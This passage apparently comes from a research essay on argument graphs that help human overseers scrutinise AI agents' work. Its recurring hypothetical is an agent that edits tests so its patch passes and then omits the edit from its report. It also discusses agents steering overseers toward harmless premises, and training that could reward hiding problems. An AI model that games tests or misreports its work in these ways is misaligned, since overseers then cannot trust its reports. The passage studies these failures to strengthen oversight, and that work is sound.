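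Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment with many more people in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*. The 103 who finished gave average ratings of 5.61 before the attack and 5.21 after the reply. Rahwan and colleagues had suggested that one objection makes people consider others they could already think of but had been ignoring. If so, showing all three arguments at once might prevent the loss of confidence, but a second group who saw them that way gave an average rating of only 5.12.

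Another explanation is that people had a different argument graph in mind. Rahwan and colleagues call their attacks "undercutting", but each one denies a premise, so in ASPIC+ it is an undermining attack. "The battery isn't working" and "the battery is working" contradict each other, so each attacks the other unless one is stronger. The grounded semantics then leaves the whole dispute undecided, and partial confidence in the first argument seems reasonable. Cramer and Guillaume found that students treated attacks of this kind as mutual in 69% of their answers, compared with 52% for experts. An overseer who denies a premise should therefore explain why their evidence is better, or readers may see only two conflicting statements.

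In a second experiment with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues compared a single reply to an objection with two replies that contradicted each other. For example, if the objection is that Cody is a bird and therefore flies, one reply is that Cody is a rabbit and the other is that Cody is a cat, and both imply that Cody is not a bird. The contradictory replies restored confidence in the original argument about as well as a single reply did.

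The grounded semantics would leave that argument undecided, as it did when two engineers gave rival explanations for a crash. People are apparently less cautious, so an overseer might accept a patch that the tool labels "undecided". The tool should explain that label and show what evidence would settle the conflict.

People also miss attacks when they read arguments in ordinary prose. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, asked 130 students to draw arrows between short arguments to show which attacked which. Working alone, the students drew 64% of the attacks the researchers expected. After discussing the arguments in groups of three to five, they drew 80%. They added few unexpected arrows in either case.

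The students then judged whether to accept each argument. In the simple case of an argument, an attacker and a reply, most final judgments followed the standard pattern, which accepts the first argument and the reply and rejects the attacker. Before the discussion, though, their judgments of the first argument were not reliably different from random. This supports having a program draw the arrows and compute the labels. As with the experiment on unrestricted rebut, agreement between people and a formal theory doesn't make a verdict true.

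### Correcting the claim or exposing the technique

*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments that tested ways to reduce a science denier's influence on an audience. It compares two kinds of objection that resemble rebutting and undercutting. A topic rebuttal gives the facts about the issue, and a technique rebuttal explains the method the denier is using to mislead people.

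A denier might say that people should refuse vaccines because no vaccine is completely safe. Evidence that vaccines prevent far more harm than they cause would be both a topic rebuttal and a rebutting attack. Pointing out that no medicine could meet a standard of complete safety would be both a technique rebuttal and an undercut.

The match isn't exact. A topic rebuttal is an undermining attack if it corrects a factual claim that the denier used as a premise. Schmid (2023), in *ESMH Summer School 2023*, lists five techniques of denial: fake experts, impossible expectations, conspiracy theories, false logic and selectivity. Exposing impossible expectations, false logic or selective evidence is usually undercutting. But showing that an expert is fake is undermining, because it denies a premise of the appeal to expert opinion. Exposing a conspiracy theory could be either, depending on whether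 the denier uses the theory as a premise or as a reason to dismiss the scientists' evidence.

Both kinds of rebuttal reduced the denier's influence, and not responding to the denier did harm. There was no evidence that complicated combinations of the two worked better than one alone. Scientific American reports that technique rebuttals are considered especially efficient. The same techniques turn up in many subjects, so someone who can recognise them needs less knowledge of each one. Undercutting gives an overseer a similar advantage, because they can look for edited tests in any patch.

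But the experiments measured attitudes towards behaviours such as vaccination and intentions to carry them out, not whether audiences became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone could use the same method to make a sound argument look suspicious, for example by accusing an agent of selecting evidence when it had reported every test. To show that exposing a technique helps oversight, an experiment would also have to include unfair accusations.

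### How much of a graph a person can use

How long people take with a graph depends on the task. In the Graphionale study, people working on verbal puzzles detected errors better with a graph than with text and took about as long, although they found the graph more demanding. But the graphs were deliberately small. When Wang and colleagues were designing them, one user suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes in each, or 20 nodes at most.

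Real arguments can easily exceed that. The chains of thought used to test ReasonDiag contained 28 to 154 checkable sentences. One user complained that once many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". An overseer can't keep that many steps in view, so a tool has to hide some of them.

Graphionale lets users open and close branches, and they rated this its most helpful feature. But a closed branch may contain the mistake. In the Hippo study, nobody closed a branch while the tree was still growing, and people said they wanted to see all the reasoning. A reasonable compromise would be to close branches by default but leave open any that contain a disputed claim or a premise without a source.

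People also need help deciding where to object. One person who used the editable text said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." All of Hippo's users answered when the system asked them a question, but they rarely changed other nodes. In an early version, Pang and colleagues asked for confirmation at every node and found that this demanded too much attention. Asking a few questions is better, but the agent under review shouldn't choose them, because it could direct the overseer to harmless premises and away from the tests it edited.

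### Considerations missing from the graph

A graph made up only of true statements can still mislead by omission. If the agent never mentions that it edited the tests, the overseer has to think of that objection unaided. In a graph like Graphionale's, which has no nodes for inference rules, the overseer also has no obvious place to attach that objection.

Before the main study, Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs supporting wrong answers. Ten left out an essential clue, 26 contained false or invented evidence, and 30 drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence. Some had more than one fault. The user results don't separate these faults, so we don't know whether the graphs helped people notice missing clues. Puzzle readers can also check the graph against every clue, whereas nobody has a complete list of the facts relevant to a patch.

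The arrangement of a graph can mislead too. Schmid warns of false balance, in which a talk show gives a science denier and a scientist equal time although nearly all scientists agree. A graph with one node for a patch and one against it can make the evidence look evenly divided, even if one node represents a hundred test runs and the other a rumour.

In the reinstatement experiments, people had less confidence in an argument after an objection and a successful reply than when nobody had raised the objection. Rahwan and colleagues therefore suggest that a persuasive AI system may do better not to raise an objection, even one it can answer. An honest agent that reports a possible problem and shows how it dealt with the problem could seem less convincing than an agent that doesn't mention it. If people's confidence determines which answers get rewarded, training could teach agents to hide such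 problems.

One partial remedy is to give the record a separate node for omissions, with text such as "I know of no other reason why passing tests would be misleading here", followed by a list of what the agent checked. This turns the omission into a premise that the overseer can attack. If the agent edited the tests, the statement is false, and proof of the edit undermines it. Hippo, ReasonDiag and Graphionale have no such node, so their studies provide no direct evidence about whether it would work.

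Listing exceptions to an argument may reassure people too much. In their third experiment, Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues first showed people general rules, including one that described how the argument could fail. In the car example, this rule was that a battery works if someone has changed it the same day. These people were more confident in the conclusion than the first group, both before the attack and after the reply. The text also included the rule that supports the argument, that a car will halt if its battery isn't working, which could explain their higher confidence. Still, a list of exceptions may not make readers more critical.

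A fuller record of the model's reasoning can sometimes reveal an omission. In ReasonDiag's second case, a model had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season. One participant noticed a branch about Roy White that stopped before reaching a result. The model had collected facts about White but never compared him with other players. Overseers can catch an omission this way only if the missing consideration appears somewhere in the reasoning, and many of them can't see the raw reasoning.

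People can also add considerations themselves. One Hippo user told the system that their friend sometimes manipulates people, and the model changed its advice to account for this. An overseer could similarly add a fact about the database that the agent lacked. But this only works for facts the overseer already knows and recognises as relevant.

For other omissions, a second model could suggest missing arguments. The results from CoDefeater and debates with a capable critic make this the most promising remedy, although they don't show that human overseers would use the suggestions well. The second model should list its concerns before it sees the agent's graph, so the graph doesn't limit what it looks for. It also needs access to the original and current test files, because the agent's report gives no sign that they differ.
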